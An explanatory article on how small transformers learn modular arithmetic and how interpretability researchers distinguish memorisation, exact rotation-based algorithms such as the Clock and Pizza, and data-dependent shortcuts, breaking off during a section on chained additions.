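# Shortcuts that small transformers learn for modular arithmetic, and how researchers detect them

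## Modular arithmetic, small transformers and the meaning of a shortcut

In modular arithmetic, counting goes up to a fixed limit and then starts again from zero, as on a clock face. Transformers are the type of neural network behind today's language models. Researchers train very small transformers, some with a single layer, on modular sums and related problems, then analyze the insides of the trained networks to find the rule that produces the answers. Often it is not the rule they expected. Some of the unexpected rules are correct on every possible input, while others work only on inputs that resemble the training examples. Researchers call both kinds shortcuts.

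### Arithmetic that wraps around

On a 12-hour clock with a 0 in place of the 12, eight hours after 7 o'clock is 3 o'clock, because 7 + 8 = 15 and dividing 15 by 12 leaves a remainder of 3. In symbols, (7 + 8) mod 12 = 3. Here 12 is the modulus, and the remainder, always between 0 and 11, is the residue. Papers on the subject usually write the task as a + b mod p, with p for the modulus because many of them choose a prime number.

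Subtraction can give a negative number. Eight hours before 3 o'clock is 3 − 8 = −5, and adding 12 turns this into 7 o'clock. Moving the hand back 8 hours has the same effect as moving it forward 4, and in general a − b gives the same residue modulo p as a + (p − b). On the clock, 8 − 3 is 5 but 3 − 8 is 7, so the order of the numbers matters. The two orders give the same result only if a and b are equal or differ by half the modulus, and the second case is impossible when the modulus is odd. With modulus 23, a rule that subtracted in the wrong order would be right on only 23 of the 529 possible pairs.

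Addition, by contrast, allows one to combine the numbers in any order and take the remainder at any point. For 7 + 8 + 9 on a 12-hour clock, one can reduce along the way (15 becomes 3, then 3 + 9 = 12 becomes 0) or add everything first and reduce once (24 becomes 0). There are therefore several correct ways to compute a long sum besides working step by step from left to right. With modulus 2, the remainder gives the total's parity, meaning whether it is odd or even.

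### One sum inside a transformer

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition with modulus 113. Its input is three tokens (the units a transformer processes): the number a, the number b and an equals sign. For the input "70 60 =", the correct output is 17, since 70 + 60 = 130 and 130 − 113 = 17.

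The network first looks up each token in a learned table, the embedding, for a vector of 128 numbers. It then adds another learned vector that marks the token's position. Each input number starts as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 70 comes after 69, so training has to build whatever order or geometry the task requires.

These vectors are the initial values of the residual stream, a vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets all the layers exchange information.

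At first the stream above the equals sign contains nothing about a or b, and attention brings that information over. Each of the network's four attention heads assigns a weight to every position, with the weights adding up to 1. The head uses these weights to average vectors derived from the positions, then adds the result to the stream at the equals sign. The heads put only 0.1 to 0.4 percent of their weight on the equals sign, so nearly everything they add comes from the two numbers.

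Next comes the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. Its 512 hidden units each compute a weighted sum of the stream and replace any negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU. That small bend allows the network to compute functions that weighted sums alone cannot express. A final matrix, the unembedding, turns the stream into 113 scores, one for each possible residue. These scores are the logits, and the residue with the highest logit is the network's answer. Written for the position of the equals sign, with E for the token's embedding, P for its position vector, h₁ to h₄ for the outputs of the heads, and A, B and U for learned matrices, the whole calculation is:

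r₀ = E + P  
r₁ = r₀ + h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + h₄  
r₂ = r₁ + B · ReLU(A · r₁)  
logits = U · r₂

Deeper transformers repeat the attention and MLP steps in each layer. Because every step only adds to the residual stream, researchers can split a final prediction into the contributions of single components. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, their survey of methods for studying network internals.

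### Why researchers choose such small problems

With modulus 113 there are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs. Nanda and colleagues trained on 30 percent of them and tested on all the others, so their test score is a full count with no sampling error. (The score stayed low until around 10,000 passes through the training data, long after the network had fitted its training examples; researchers call this delayed jump grokking.)

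Researchers also know at least one exact way to get each answer. For a single sum, you add the numbers and subtract p if the total reaches p. For a chain of operations, you work out each intermediate value and use it in the next step. The reference procedure is the step-by-step method that researchers intended the network to learn, and it gives them something definite to search for. If a chain passes through the values 5, 12 and 3, they can check whether 5 and 12 appear anywhere inside the network before it produces 3.

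Controlling the training data lets researchers rule out other explanations for a model's correct answers. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) studied chains of additions and subtractions and chose modulus 23 partly so that every number would remain a single token. They also removed test problems whose opening steps matched those of a training problem beyond the first step, because the network could have memorized the intermediate result. Such precautions are rarely possible with questions about people and places, since the relevant names may have appeared together in the training text. These controlled tasks are less realistic, however, so a finding about a three-layer network that multiplies residues may not carry over to a large model that reads prose.

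### Three meanings of "shortcut"

In the older and more familiar sense, a shortcut is a rule that works because of a regularity in the training data and fails without it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a small network trained to sort pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers broke the link between shape and location, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to classify the objects by location instead of shape.

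*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) uses "shortcut" in a different sense, to mean a calculation that reaches the same result as the step-by-step procedure in far fewer sequential steps. Suppose someone either flips a light switch or leaves it alone at each of a thousand moments. One can follow the switch's state through all thousand moments, or count the flips and check whether the total is odd. A single transformer layer can carry out the counting method, with attention adding up the flips in parallel and the MLP taking the remainder. This method gives the right state for every possible sequence of that length. The networks that Liu and colleagues trained were less robust than this exact method, and did poorly on sequence lengths absent from their training.

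"Shortcut" can also mean ignoring information that the task itself discards. Doubling on the 12-hour clock sends 3 to 6, and it also sends 9 to 6, since 18 wraps around to 6. No answer after the doubling can depend on whether the starting point was 3 or 9, so a network doesn't need to track the difference. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied chains in which each step multiplies a running value by a new number, adds 1 and takes the remainder modulo 50. When the new number is 10, the multiplication reduces the 50 possible values to 5, and only the old value's remainder on division by 5 matters. After a few such steps, most of the early history is irrelevant, and a short summary plus the last few inputs often determines the answer.

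From here on, a shortcut is any rule that gives right answers on the training distribution without carrying out the reference procedure. The training distribution is the population of inputs from which the researchers sampled their examples. The definition includes the location rule for stars and moons, the counting method for the switch, and the discarded history in Liang and Pan's chains. It excludes pure memorization, because a network that has only stored its training examples fails on new examples from the same population.

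A shortcut may or may not be correct on all inputs. Combining the numbers in a chain directly, without computing its intermediate variables, gives the exact answer if the chain contains only additions. Lin and colleagues found that networks using this shortcut fail on steps such as b = 3 − a, where the variable a is subtracted and the order of subtraction matters.

### Inputs unlike the training data

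Test inputs are in-distribution if they come from the same population as the training examples, and out-of-distribution if they differ from that population in some stated way. Researchers studying modular arithmetic have changed several different things to produce out-of-distribution inputs, so the term means little without a description of what changed.

One option is to test on more steps than the training data contain. Lin and colleagues trained on chains of one to five operations and tested on chains of six and seven. Another is to keep the length the same and test on sums that are rare in the training data. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) trained networks on ordinary addition of two to four numbers below 1,000, then tested them on sums with the largest possible carry in every column, sums of closely related numbers, and totals near a digit boundary. A popular training method for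 modular addition of many numbers creates a similar gap between training and test data on purpose. According to *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus* (2026), the method sets many of the numbers in the training sums to zero, so the totals wrap around the modulus fewer times and the task is easier to learn, while the numbers in the test sums are all drawn uniformly.

The presentation of a problem can also change while the arithmetic stays the same. In *Mitigating Position-Shift Failures in Text-Based Modular Arithmetic*, Yudin (2026) gave a network sums as text, then moved the same kind of expression further along the line or put it into unfamiliar wording.

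Finally, researchers can reverse a correlation. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained networks to determine whether the sum of five numbers was odd or even, and arranged some of the training sets so that the parity of the largest number usually matched the answer. Their adversarial split, a test set on which the suspected shortcut always gives the wrong answer, contained only examples where the two parities differed. A network that relied entirely on the largest number would score zero on this set, while one that guessed would score about 50 percent. A score near zero is much more informative than one near chance because it points to a particular rule, while a fall to chance shows only that the network's previous method no longer works.

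High accuracy on held-out examples, which come from the same distribution as the training data but are kept out of training, cannot show whether a network has learned modular addition or a shortcut. Suppose a network trains on the 12-hour clock but sees only pairs whose total is 11 or less. Plain addition and modular addition give the same answers on all such pairs, so both rules score 100 percent on any held-out set of that kind, however large. Testing 7 + 8 would separate them, because plain addition gives 15 and modular addition gives 3. Yudin's network answered 96.8 percent of held-out pairs correctly in the familiar format but 14.9 percent across a range of starting positions, so its rule must have depended on where the digits stood.

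A network that scores perfectly on its training and validation data can still make rare errors. In one experiment in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (2026), transformers judge whether a proposed binary sum is correct, and the wrong proposals differ from the true sum by a single bit. Networks that make no mistakes in training or validation are then tested on a reserved quarter of all the number pairs. The paper's term for a network that errs on these reserved pairs is "deceiver", though the word implies no intention.

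Passing an out-of-distribution test does not by itself show which method a network uses. In the light-switch problem, a network that counts flips correctly at every length will pass any test, and so will one that tracks the switch step by step. Researchers have to examine the networks' internal calculations to tell them apart.

### Four tools for looking inside

Researchers mostly rely on probes, the logit lens, activation patching and ablation. All four work with activations, the numbers a network computes while processing an input. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes probes and the logit lens, which find correlations by observing a network, from activation patching, which intervenes on the network and can support causal claims. Ablation is also an intervention.

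**Probes.** A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some quantity from a network's activations while the network stays fixed. Liang and Pan's probes take a vector of 256 numbers from the residual stream and predict which of 50 residues an intermediate value has. Guessing would be right 2 percent of the time, so an accuracy near 100 percent on new examples means that the activations contain the value in an easily readable form. This evidence is correlational. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) cautions that a probe can succeed on information that the network never uses. Similarly, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the many probing studies of the late 2010s catalogued in detail what activations contain but left open what one may conclude from finding it there.

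The **logit lens** applies the network's own output layer to the residual stream at an earlier layer or position, as if the calculation had ended there. This gives a probability for each possible answer and requires no new training. If an intermediate value in a chain of operations receives a high probability before the final answer appears, the network has already encoded that value in roughly the form it uses for outputs. In chains with two operations, Liang and Pan found average probabilities between 0.36 and 0.71 for the correct intermediate value, compared with 0.02 if the probability were spread evenly over 50 residues. This evidence is also correlational, since the procedure doesn't test whether later layers depend on the value.

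**Activation patching.** Researchers run the network on an input it answers correctly and save its activations. They run it again on a corrupted input, with one number changed, and during this run they overwrite one activation with the saved copy. If the original answer returns, the activation carried information that the output depends on. Liang and Pan express the effect as a lift:

lift = (patched accuracy − corrupted accuracy) / (clean accuracy − corrupted accuracy)

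A lift of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and a lift of 1 means full recovery. If the clean runs are always right, the corrupted runs are right 10 percent of the time and patching raises that to 55 percent, the lift is 45/90, or one half. Lin and colleagues patch in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, and measure how far the logit of the right answer falls. Patching gives causal evidence, but papers differ on how much it shows. *Agentic Large Language Models* uses the phrase "rigorous causal proof", while *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) more cautiously treats a positive result as evidence that an activation contributes under a specified set-up, not as an explanation of the whole algorithm. The cautious reading is safer because the result depends on which inputs the researchers compare and how they measure the change.

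**Ablation.** Ablating a component means removing it, usually by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs, to see how the network performs without it. Nanda and colleagues did this to their addition network and tracked the loss, a penalty that grows as the network gives the right answer less probability. The intact network had a loss of 0.00000024. Setting the attention heads to zero raised it to 24.3, far worse than the roughly 4.7 that results from spreading probability evenly over 113 residues. Cutting the direct path that carries the stream around the MLP left accuracy unchanged. This is again causal evidence that the network needs the heads but not that path. Ablation alone does not reveal what the heads compute. Researchers can also cut a single connection by forcing the attention weight between chosen positions to zero, which is called an attention knockout.

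## Adding two numbers: memorising the table, using symmetry, or computing with rotations

The simplest way for a network to fit a set of sums without learning a rule is to memorize them. A network trained on 30 percent of the answer table for addition modulo 113 could store all of the roughly 3,830 answers individually. Memorization gets every training pair right but doesn't help with the other pairs, so it is the baseline for judging anything else a network does with a + b mod p.

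### From memorizing to generalizing

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, first reported that small transformers can memorize part of a table and then, much later, fill in the missing entries. They gave each number a different arbitrary symbol, so filling in the table resembled solving a sudoku. On division modulo 97, with half the table for training, a two-layer transformer was almost perfect on its training examples in under 1,000 optimization steps, but needed close to a million to do as well on the rest of the table. On some tables, the networks failed to generalize. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they never did so within the allotted training time, even with 95 percent of the table for training.

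Nanda and colleagues' addition network followed the same course. They trained it for 40,000 passes through the data with weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each update, so a weight stays large only if the training examples keep pushing it up. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularization. However, Power and colleagues' division network grokked without weight decay, which they left out to show how late the jump can come.

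A network can replace a memorised table with a general rule even when the table already fits its training data. The usual explanation, which Barez and colleagues review, is that two circuits compete. A stored table needs more weight for each additional entry, while a general rule needs the same amount however many sums it covers. Once both fit the training data, weight decay favours whichever needs less. This account also predicted that a network can go back to memorising if training continues on too little data, and that it may generalise only partially with an intermediate amount. Experiments then confirmed both predictions.

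### Adding by rotation

The general rule that Nanda and colleagues found does not involve adding 70 and 60 to get 130. It uses angles. Place the p residues evenly around a circle, so that a sits at the angle wa, with w = 2π/p. Its coordinates are cos(wa) and sin(wa). Adding b means turning by a further wb, and since a full turn leads back to the start, the wrap-around happens by itself. The coordinates of the sum follow from two identities of school trigonometry:

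cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)  
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The network then needs a score for every candidate answer c. Turning back by the angle wc and taking the cosine gives one:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This equals 1 when c is the correct residue and is smaller for every other c. The embedding supplies the sines and cosines of a and b, and the attention heads and the MLP together compute the products in the first two identities. Because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed for each c, the last step is a weighted sum that the output matrices can compute. Zhong, Liu and colleagues named this procedure the Clock in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023).

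On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees. To add 7 and 8, we start with 7 at 210 degrees, with cosine −0.87 and sine −0.5, and 8 at 240 degrees, with cosine −0.5 and sine −0.87. The identities give a cosine of 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and a sine of 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. That point is at 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock.

The scores on this circle are close together, with 1 for the correct answer and 0.87 for 2 and 4 o'clock. A second circle helps separate them if each hour on it is 150 degrees instead of 30, so that neighboring hours lie far apart. In the papers' notation, this circle has frequency k = 5, with w_k = 2πk/p.

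| Candidate answer | Score at frequency 1 | Score at frequency 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 or 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 or 11 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 8 or 10 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The lead over the best wrong answer has grown from 0.13 to 1. With modulus 113 a single circle of frequency 1 would be far worse, since the neighbors of the correct answer score 0.998. The network of Nanda and colleagues uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, then for 70 + 60 the correct answer, 17, would score 5 and its neighbor 18 about −2. In general the logits are approximately

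logit(c) = Σ α_k cos(w_k(a + b − c)),

where the sum runs over the key frequencies and α_k is the weight of each.

### How to tell the Clock from a stored table

Fourier analysis rewrites any list of numbers as a sum of waves and gives the strength of each. Nanda and colleagues applied it to the embedding, treating each coordinate as a signal that runs from residue 0 to residue 112. In the trained network, only six of the 56 possible frequencies had appreciable strength, a pattern there would be no reason to expect from a stored table. Later parts of the network used five of the six. For 433 of the 512 hidden units in the MLP, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained over 85 percent of the unit's variation.

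Ablations give stronger evidence than these patterns. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except those frequencies lowered it by 70 percent, so the rest was slightly harmful noise. When the researchers replaced the logits with the formula above, after fitting its five weights, the test loss fell by about 80 percent. When they deleted the ten directions in the MLP's activations that carry the sine and cosine of each key frequency, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than guessing evenly among the 113 residues.

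After working out the final algorithm, Nanda and colleagues examined checkpoints saved during training. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change gradually while test accuracy seems flat. Restricted loss is the loss when the logits keep only the key frequencies, so it falls as the Clock develops. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the key frequencies are removed. It stays low while the network relies on memorized answers, which are spread over all frequencies, and rises as the network starts to depend on the Clock.

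Until about epoch 1,400, the excluded loss fell together with the training loss, a sign of memorization. From then until epoch 9,400, the training and test losses hardly moved, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall. The network was building the Clock while still getting held-out sums wrong. The test loss dropped only when weight decay removed the memorized answers, between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, so the sudden drop was the end of a gradual process.

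These measures can be computed only after training, because they require the key frequencies of the finished network. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, avoid this problem by measuring the share of the variation in the hidden units that depends on a + b alone. They trained networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 31. While the training loss varied by less than 8 percent, this share rose from about 0.02 to 0.12 and held-out accuracy rose from zero to above 90 percent. They also fitted a new output layer to the hidden units, using only training pairs. It reached 90 percent accuracy on held-out pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network's own output layer did, so the hidden units already contained the information needed for new sums while the network still got them wrong.

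Peaks in a Fourier spectrum are weak evidence by themselves. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) found that some frequencies also stood out in networks that never generalized, although much less sharply. Using the spectrum as a progress measure would have wrongly indicated slight progress in those networks.

### The Pizza

The Clock requires multiplying a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. Attention can do this because a head's attention weights depend on the input and multiply the vectors it moves. Zhong and colleagues removed that possibility by training one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59 with attention fixed at constant, equal weights, so the MLP received only the sum of the two embeddings. These networks also reached perfect accuracy, using a different method.

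Imagine the two numbers as points on the circle and take the point halfway between them. Its coordinates are

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The first factor is a length, possibly negative, that depends on how far apart a and b are. The second is a direction at half the angle of the sum. All pairs with the same sum therefore have their midpoints on one line through the center. On the 12-hour clock, 7 + 8 and 0 + 3 both equal 3. The midpoint of 7 and 8 lies at 225 degrees, and the midpoint of 0 and 3 lies opposite it, at 45 degrees. A network can find the answer by working out which pair of opposite slices contains the midpoint, which is why the method is called Pizza.

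To convert the half angle into a full one while ignoring which side of the center the point is on, it is enough to take absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Two ReLU units can compute an absolute value. The resulting logits are

logit(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is the Clock's formula times a factor that depends on a − b. For 7 + 8 that factor is 0.97. For 5 + 10, which has the same answer, it is only 0.26. For numbers exactly opposite each other, such as 1 and 7, it is zero: the midpoint is the center of the circle, as it is for 2 and 8, and nothing remains to distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. An odd modulus has no exact opposites, but pairs that come close are still hard.

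Because both kinds of network score 100 percent, accuracy cannot separate them. Zhong and colleagues used several other tests:

- **Gradient symmetry.** They measured how the logits respond to small changes in the embedding of a and in that of b. If the network uses only the sum of the two, the responses are the same. The average similarity was 99 percent in the network with constant attention and 33 percent in the one with ordinary attention.
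- **Distance irrelevance.** This number, between 0 and 1, compares the spread of the correct logits among pairs with the same a − b with their spread over all pairs. A low value means that a − b accounts for most of the variation, as the Pizza formula predicts. The two networks had values of 0.17 and 0.85.
- **Circle isolation.** Keeping only one circle of the embedding left the constant-attention network with 32.8 percent accuracy, and it failed completely at particular values of a − b. With three circles it had 91.4 percent. The ordinary network was right every time with three circles, and its accuracy did not vary with a − b.

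After isolating single circles in the constant-attention network, the researchers also found that the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variation in the logits, while the Clock formula explained about 75 percent.

The isolation test also shows how the Pizza becomes reliable. Two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another, so several flawed copies together make few mistakes. In *Clustering and Alignment*, Muşat (2024) studied networks whose two-dimensional embeddings have no room for a second copy. With modulus 17, networks whose embeddings formed a circle averaged between 60 and 77 percent accuracy on held-out pairs, depending on the weight decay. Other networks arranged their embeddings in a grid, often with defects, and got fewer sums right when the grid had more defects.

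Zhong and colleagues then mixed constant and learned attention in varying proportions. Networks with little learned attention mostly used the Pizza, while those with a lot mostly used the Clock. The transition was fairly sharp and occurred at a higher proportion of learned attention in wider networks. Some networks fit neither description. Only about a third of the accurate one-layer transformers met a strict criterion for circular embeddings, and at most 12 percent of those with two to four layers did. The embeddings of the rest formed lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not determine how those networks add.

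### One algorithm or several?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one procedure. They model it on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which a residue modulo 12 is determined by its remainders on division by 3 and by 4. For 7 + 8, the remainders add up to 0 modulo 3 and to 3 modulo 4, and 3 is the only hour that fits both. Each remainder corresponds to a set of evenly spaced hours, called a coset, and the answer is the hour that the two sets share.

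A prime modulus cannot be split in this way, so McCracken and colleagues introduce approximate cosets, which are groups of numbers that lie close together when counting in steps of a certain size. On the 12-hour clock, a wave of frequency 5 that peaks at 0 is positive at 2, 7, 0, 5 and 10, which are neighbors when counting in fives. A wave of frequency 1 with the same peak is positive at 10, 11, 0, 1 and 2. Only 10, 0 and 2 belong to both groups, and more frequencies would narrow the choice. In a network, the waves peak at the correct answer instead of at 0, and the output layer adds them up.

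The theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For modulus 113, the paper's formula gives six randomly chosen frequencies as enough for a 90 percent chance that the correct answer leads every wrong one by a tenth of its score. That is close to the five that Nanda and colleagues found. Across many moduli, the counts in Clock networks, Pizza networks and plain multilayer perceptrons all followed logarithmic curves. When McCracken and colleagues renumbered the residues according to each unit's step size, units from the three types of network looked alike. With modulus 66, which unlike 113 is not prime, the networks tended to use frequencies that correspond to exact cosets.

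*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes a related hypothesis, that the architectures compute the same map and differ only in the intermediate steps. A pair of positions on two circles is a point on a torus, the surface of a ring, and modular addition maps the torus onto a single circle.

The evidence for a common template is good, at least where single waves describe the hidden units well. They often do not in the later layers of transformers, where McCracken and colleagues had to add terms in a + b. The template also leaves out what separates the Clock from the Pizza. A Pizza network fails on nearly opposite numbers when it is reduced to one circle, but a Clock network reduced the same way does not, so predicting errors after damage or pruning still requires the more detailed description.

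The Clock is a shortcut in the broad sense, because it never computes the ordinary sum 130 or subtracts 113; 130 and 17 are the same angle. It is not a shortcut in the narrower sense of Geirhos and colleagues, because it relies on the definition of modular addition rather than on an accident of the training data. The reference procedure of adding and then subtracting is also an odd standard for a network whose input symbols have no order or size. Calling the Clock a shortcut is fair only if one adds that its rule is exact for every pair. That guarantee applies to residues presented as single symbols, and networks that read sums as text, like Yudin's, can still fail when the text changes position.

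### What mirror pairs contribute

Between storing a table and computing with rotations lies a modest improvement on memorizing. Since a + b = b + a, a network that has stored the answer to 70 + 60 could reuse it for 60 + 70. Suppose that a random fraction f of all ordered pairs goes into training. Both members of a mirror pair stay out with probability (1 − f)², so the share of ordered pairs that appear in training either directly or as a mirror image is

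1 − (1 − f)².

At f = 0.40 this is 0.64, and at f = 0.30 it is 0.51. Among the held-out pairs, the share with a mirror image in training is f. A network that had memorized its examples and learned only that order is irrelevant would therefore get about 40 percent of held-out pairs right at f = 0.40, so accuracy near 100 percent requires the network to have learned something more.

Mirror pairs may still help a network to find the general rule. Tian and colleagues tested this with a two-layer transformer and addition modulo 97. With a random half of the table for training, the network grokked. They then kept the size of the training set but put both members of every mirror pair on the same side of the split, so that no held-out sum had its mirror image in training. In ten runs, accuracy on held-out sums stayed low throughout. When they separated some of the mirror pairs again, grokking returned.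 They compared these runs with random splits by computing the coverage, meaning the share of mirror pairs with at least one member in training:

| Training data | Coverage | Complete grokking |
|---|---|---|
| Half the table, all mirror pairs kept together | 0.500 | No |
| Half the table, 70% of mirror pairs kept together | 0.648 | No |
| Half the table, 60% of mirror pairs kept together | 0.680 | Yes |
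| Random 40% of the table | 0.637 | No |
| Random 45% of the table | 0.695 | Yes |

Both series change from failure to success at a coverage of roughly two thirds. Tian and colleagues conclude that coverage reflects the useful information in a training set better than its size does. But the threshold is not general, since Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked when trained on a random 30 percent of the data, a coverage of about 0.51. Nanda and colleagues used strong weight decay and Tian and colleagues used none, so the coverage a network needs probably depends on how it is trained.

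Experiments with another type of learner suggest a different explanation. *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026) studies recursive feature machines, which learn useful features of the data but are not neural networks. They fail on modular arithmetic when the split between training and test data respects a symmetry of the task, such as swapping a and b. In some cases, moving a single random point from the training set to the test set raised test accuracy from 0 to 98 percent. The move helped because it broke the symmetry of the split. It did not change the coverage, since the point's mirror image stayed in the training set. A slight asymmetry was not enough for the transformers of Tian and colleagues, so the two kinds of learner may fail for different reasons.

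*Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) divides training into memorization, then the acquisition of symmetry, then the geometric organization of the embeddings. For addition, researchers can detect the second stage by comparing the network's output probabilities for sums that must be equal, such as a + b and b + a.

Subtraction lacks this symmetry, because swapping the two numbers usually changes the answer. The two answers always add up to zero modulo p, but a network can use this only after learning which residues are each other's negatives. It needs the same knowledge to find another subtraction with the same answer. On the 12-hour clock, for example, 8 − 3 equals 9 − 4, where 9 and 4 are the negatives of 3 and 8. The 2026 symmetry study therefore has to use a different identity for subtraction. Power and colleagues found that a − b tends to need more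 training data than a + b. They suspect this is partly because a transformer can treat both orders of an addition alike just by ignoring the position vectors.

### Multiplication as addition in disguise

Relabeling the nonzero residues turns multiplication modulo a prime into addition. Modulo 7, the powers of 3, starting with 3⁰, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, and then 1 again, so every nonzero residue is a power of 3. The exponent is called the discrete logarithm. To multiply 6 by 4, we add their exponents, 3 and 4, modulo 6 to get 1, so the product is 3¹ = 3. This matches the remainder when 24 is divided by 7. Power and colleagues pointed out that a network given only arbitrary symbols cannot distinguish multiplication of nonzero residues modulo p from addition modulo p − 1.

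Even so, earlier studies of trained networks reported that multiplication used all frequencies at once, unlike the handful used for addition. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, attributes this to the order in which those researchers had listed the numbers. He trained the one-layer transformer of Nanda and colleagues on multiplication modulo 113 and analyzed it twice. With the residues in their usual order, the spectrum of the embedding was flat, and none of the 512 hidden units was tuned to a single frequency. With the residues sorted by discrete logarithm, four frequencies stood out and 496 units were each tuned to one. The logits then have the Clock's form, with exponents in place of the numbers themselves:

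logit(c) = Σ A_k cos(2πk(log a + log b − log c)/112).

One of the four frequencies, 56, records only whether the exponent is odd or even.

Nguyen found the same mechanism for ten primes and, with modulus 113, in about 80 percent of random starting points. He relied on patterns in weights and activations and did not run the ablations that Nanda and colleagues used for addition, so his causal evidence is weaker. Even so, the result shows that a flat spectrum, which one would expect from a memorized table, can also come from an exact algorithm when the researcher views the numbers in the wrong order.

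### Same algorithm, different circuits

A network can learn the rotation algorithm without grokking, the delayed jump in test accuracy, and how it learns affects its internal layout more than it affects the algorithm. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) trained networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 113 and varied the size of the initial weights. Networks with large initial weights grokked, while in those with small ones training and test accuracy rose more or less together. Both groups learned hidden units tuned to single frequencies, but some of the networks with small initial weights tolerated the removal of far more weights.

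Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, varied the learning rule, the method that turns errors into changes of the weights. Their networks were multilayer perceptrons with two hidden layers of 256 units, trained on addition modulo 31. To measure how many units in the first layer share the work, they took the total strength a_j of each unit's outgoing weights and computed an effective number of units:

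(Σ a_j)² / Σ a_j².

The effective number of units is 256 if all are equally strong and 1 if only one is active. Ordinary training with Adam, a standard optimizer, produced an effective number of about 154. When the researchers rescaled the error signal to be the same size for every unit in the layer, the number rose to 254 and test accuracy fell from 99.8 to 97.6 percent. Both networks still used rotations, and in each case a fitted trigonometric formula alone classified every held-out pair correctly.

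The cause was weight decay, which steadily shrinks a network's weights. Under ordinary training, some units receive too weak a signal to counteract this, and they fade away. The size of a circuit therefore depends partly on the training method, and a small circuit doesn't prove that the task needs only a few units. Networks with the smaller circuit learned subtraction in 640 further epochs, compared with 1,540 for those with the larger circuit and 1,410 for a network starting from scratch, largely because they could use the idle units.

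Some learning rules never led to the algorithm. With sign-SGD, which uses only the direction, not the size, of each weight's error signal, the networks fitted every training pair, but their accuracy on the held-out pairs stayed near zero for 15,000 epochs.

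## Chains of additions and subtractions given in order

Lin and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on chains of additions and subtractions. They found good evidence that the network computes step by step when the equations are given in the order of calculation. This does not show that the network uses the variable names, because it can solve ordered equations without them.

### The problems and the training data

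In one problem, the network is given a = 1 + 4, d = 5 − a, c = 1 + d and must find c. The first equation adds or subtracts two numbers, and each later one adds or subtracts a number and the variable defined in the previous equation. All arithmetic is modulo 23. Here a is 5, d is 0 and c is 1. The network must give the answer as its next token, without writing down a or d first.

The network has the same design as GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, but it was trained from random weights on only these problems. To help it with chains longer than any in its training data, Lin and colleagues replaced GPT-2's position vectors with rotary position embeddings. These rotate each vector that attention compares through an angle that grows with the token's position, so the comparison depends on the distance between two tokens rather than their absolute positions.

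The training set had 25,000 templates for each length from two to five steps, plus every possible one-step problem. A template fixes the numbers and signs but not the variable names. Lin and colleagues filled in each template twice with random letters, which gave about 202,000 examples. They avoided names in a fixed sequence, such as v0, v1 and v2, because these would reveal the order of calculation. In early trials with one set of letters per template, the network failed even on its training templates when the letters were new. Changing the learning rate or the weight decay did not help, but adding a second set of letters solved the problem.

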